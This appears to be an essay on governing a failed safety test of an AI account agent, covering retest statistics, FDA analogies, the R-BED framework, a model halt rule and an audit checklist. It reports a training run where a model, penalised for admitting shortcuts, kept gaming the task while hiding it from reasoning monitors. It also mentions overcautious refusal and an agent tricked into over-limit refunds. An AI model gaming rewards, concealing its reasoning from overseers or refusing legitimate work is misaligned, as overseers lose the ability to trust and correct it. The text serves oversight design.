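Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning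 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end, and those the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often, which suggests that basing the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them.

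The same effect could invalidate the account agent's retest. Suppose the developer looks for unauthorised actions by reading the agent's reasoning, and this method misses 36.4% of them. With 299 apparently clean runs, the developer could claim only that the true failure rate is below about 1.6% (1% ÷ 0.636). Supporting the original 1% limit would take about 470 such runs. The 36.4% is Google's figure, used here for illustration, and the share missed might be higher or lower for another model. Counting failures from the server's record of what the agent changed would be better, because that record doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

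METR's example framework asks developers to tell evaluators whether training penalised a model for reasoning that showed deception or other misbehaviour. The account agent's engineers should disclose this before the retest, so the testers know how much to trust the agent's reasoning.

Retraining can also make the agent too cautious. An agent that refuses every difficult task takes no unauthorised actions, but customers may respond by giving it unlimited permissions. The retest should therefore require the agent to complete a minimum share of legitimate tasks.

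Adding a permission server has a different weakness, which is that the agent may keep attempting forbidden actions. In an invented example in R-BED, a customer-service agent is tricked into attempting refunds above its limit. After the repair it still attempts them, but customers are safer because a separate server blocks all 60 attempts in a test. A developer that makes this kind of repair should report attempted and completed actions separately. If the attempts continue, safety depends entirely on the server, so any fault in it should trigger a halt.

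### Retesting and deciding whether to resume

The developer in the example adds the server and retrains the agent. Someone outside the repair team then runs the retest on tasks the engineers have not seen. The FDA similarly says that a company's retesting plan should often include a second analyst, who should be at least as experienced as the first.

FDA inspectors have found companies repeating a test until it passed and then ignoring the earlier failures, which the agency calls "testing into compliance". It advises companies to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not to change it in response to the results.

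The developer allows two attempts. As in a drug trial that analyzes its data more than once, each attempt needs a stricter standard than a single attempt would, to keep the total risk of a false pass at 5%. If the developer divides the risk equally, each attempt gets 2.5% and requires at least 368 clean runs. If it instead assigns 4% to the first attempt and 1% to the second, the first requires 321 clean runs and the second 459.

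This calculation treats the repaired agent as a new system with its own 5% risk. If the repairs did nothing, an agent at the limit would have had just under a 10% chance of passing at least one of the three tests, including the original. A developer that wants to keep the total risk across all three tests at 5% should require 408 clean runs in each from the start.

The developer also can't add the retest to the original result. If the agent completed 613 more runs without a failure, the combined total would be four failures in 913 runs, just enough to meet the 1% limit. But the total would mix results from before and after the repair, and the developer would have chosen the number of runs after seeing the failures. The FDA rejects a similar practice. If a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled dose and tests give 89%, 90% and 91%, the average is within the range, but the company should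 judge the batch on the individual results.

If the agent fails one of the 368 runs in its first retest, the developer has to find the cause and make another repair before using its second attempt. If the agent then completes 368 new runs without a failure, the developer may release it. The approval should expire on a set date, or earlier if the developer makes a major change to the model, since the test covered the old version.

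If the second attempt fails, the developer abandons this version but could still sell one that can only look things up. The two-attempt limit will occasionally eliminate a good agent, but an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of passing at least once.

### R-BED's default responses

R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), which Srivastava published in November 2026, is a more general attempt to connect results to decisions. It has five possible decisions: deploy, restrict, escalate, remediate and stop. It also suggests default responses to problems that arise after a system is authorised.

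| What happens | Default response |
|---|---|
| The system causes harm that is severe or irreversible | Stop until a review is complete |
| A safeguard against such harm fails a drill or retest | Escalate; stop if no other safeguard remains |
| Monitoring crosses a warning limit without any harm | Escalate to the person responsible for the risk; restrict use if the limit concerns the scale of use |
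| Evidence expires or a change invalidates it | Treat the safety claim as unresolved; for severe or irreversible harm, allow restricted use at most |
| Near misses keep occurring in the same way | Remediate and retest |
| Staff can't keep up with the alerts | Escalate |

The last response is useful because few company policies specify what to do when a monitoring team has more alerts than it can read. A backlog is a failed check because unread alerts give no protection.

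Some of the defaults need more detail before a developer can use them. "Repeated near misses" could mean two or 20, and escalation needs a named recipient and a deadline. The account agent's four failures in 300 runs would leave its safety claim unresolved, so under R-BED's rules the developer couldn't fully deploy the agent if an unauthorised change could cause severe or irreversible harm.

There is no evidence yet that R-BED leads to better decisions. Srivastava demonstrates it on the refund agent, whose test results are all invented, and supplies a program that checks the arithmetic. The paper lists seven hypotheses for others to test, but nobody has tested any of them. One is that the rules would block decisions that experts consider unsupported without blocking many that they support. Srivastava also acknowledges not being independent of the method. R-BED is therefore best used as a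 list of situations that a rule should cover.

### A model rule

The following rule would cover the account agent:

1. Before release, the agent must complete 299 fresh test runs without an unauthorised action. Any other outcome, including an unfinished or disputed test, is a failure.
2. Within an hour of the first failure, the duty engineer removes the power to make changes from every version that may share the fault.
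3. The safety lead informs the board and the outside reviewer within one working day.
4. Use may resume only after a written diagnosis, a repair and 368 fresh runs without an unauthorised action, conducted by people outside the repair team.
5. The developer may attempt this retest twice. If both attempts fail, it abandons the version.
6. Only the reviewer may void a run, and only on recorded evidence that a test fault caused the result.
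7. Only the board and the reviewer together may grant an exception. It covers one named use, lasts at most 30 days and is public.
8. Changes to this rule do not affect tests already under way.

The first clause allows no failures because that is the easiest standard to apply. However, a good agent, with a true failure rate of 0.1%, will fail the check about a quarter of the time. A developer that finds this too high could instead require 473 runs and allow one failure.

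An inconclusive result counts as a failure because the developer would otherwise benefit from a weak test. The FDA is more flexible. For example, a company may decide to release a batch if one sample measures 89.5% against a minimum of 90%, but seven retests all come out near 99% and a full investigation finds nothing wrong. That makes sense for a well-mixed sample, where each retest measures nearly the same thing, but less sense for an agent that fails occasionally. An agent that fails 1.3% of runs has about a 50% chance of completing the next 50 without a failure.

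The duty engineer acts first because a meeting could take days to arrange. The clause covers versions that "may" share the fault, so the engineer doesn't have to prove that they do. Clause 2 would have removed the older version's power to make changes, and the developer would have needed an exception to let customers approve changes by hand. That exception would be reasonable because customers depend on the product and the approvals reduce the danger.

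Informing the board and the reviewer within a day makes it harder for the developer to drop the result quietly. The written diagnosis discourages engineers from changing the agent at random until it passes. Clause 6 gives the power to void runs to someone who does not benefit from a pass.

A rule with no exceptions might be safer in theory, but the developer would be more likely to rewrite it in an emergency. Clause 7 instead requires the reviewer's consent for an exception, which works like an ethics board's veto. The rule makes no exception for cases where competitors have weaker safeguards, because a rival's faulty agent does not make this one less likely to change the wrong account. Leaving out that exception would be harder to defend for a risk that depends on what every developer does, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause.

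The last clause prevents the developer from loosening the limit after seeing a bad result. The developer must still be able to stop a test that turns out to be badly designed, but under clause 1 an unfinished test is a failure, so stopping can't lead directly to a release.

The one-hour, one-day and 30-day limits are judgements, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones. The test plan also has to define what counts as an unauthorised action and set the minimum share of tasks that the agent must complete. The reviewer should have a fixed term, so that the developer can't easily replace them with someone more lenient.

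### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should begin by putting the records in date order, because many evasions appear as steps in the wrong order. For example, a test plan written after the first run may have been designed to fit the result. METR's example framework has developers record every departure from it and the reasons, and an auditor can compare that list with the records.

The auditor should have every run scored again from the server's records, using different software, because reading a few sample runs can easily miss scoring errors. Under METR's framework, the developer's report includes at least five random samples from each evaluation. If the scoring software had missed four failures among 368 runs, five random samples would have about a 5% chance of including one of them. Even 50 samples would miss all four more than half the time.

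A complete set of records doesn't prove that the agent is safe. Srivastava notes that a system can satisfy all of R-BED's rules and still be unsafe if the tests were poor. So the auditor should also ask someone who does similar work for a living whether the test tasks are realistic.

| Step | Record to ask for | Sign that the developer skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the limit | Dated test plan with the limit, number of runs and failures allowed | The plan is newer than the first run |
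| Run the test | Logs of every run, including unfinished ones, and the computing bill | The bill covers far more runs than the developer reported |
| Halt | Server record of when the agent lost its permissions | The agent made changes after the deadline |
| Set the scope | List of other versions checked, with their results | The list contains only the version that failed |
| Give notice | Dated messages to the board and reviewer | The first message announces both the failure and the repair |
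| Diagnose | Written cause, with evidence for each voided run | The developer looked for test faults only in failed runs |
| Repair | Full list of changes, including any penalty on written reasoning | The reasoning looks better, but the server still records as many attempts |
| Retest | Source of the tasks, names of the testers and results of every attempt | Test tasks appear in the training data, or the testers report to the head of the repair team |
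| Resume or abandon | Signed decision with an expiry date | Customers had access before the signature, or the abandoned version returned under a new name |
| Grant an exception | Reasons, both approvals, the named use and the end date | The developer keeps renewing the same exception |
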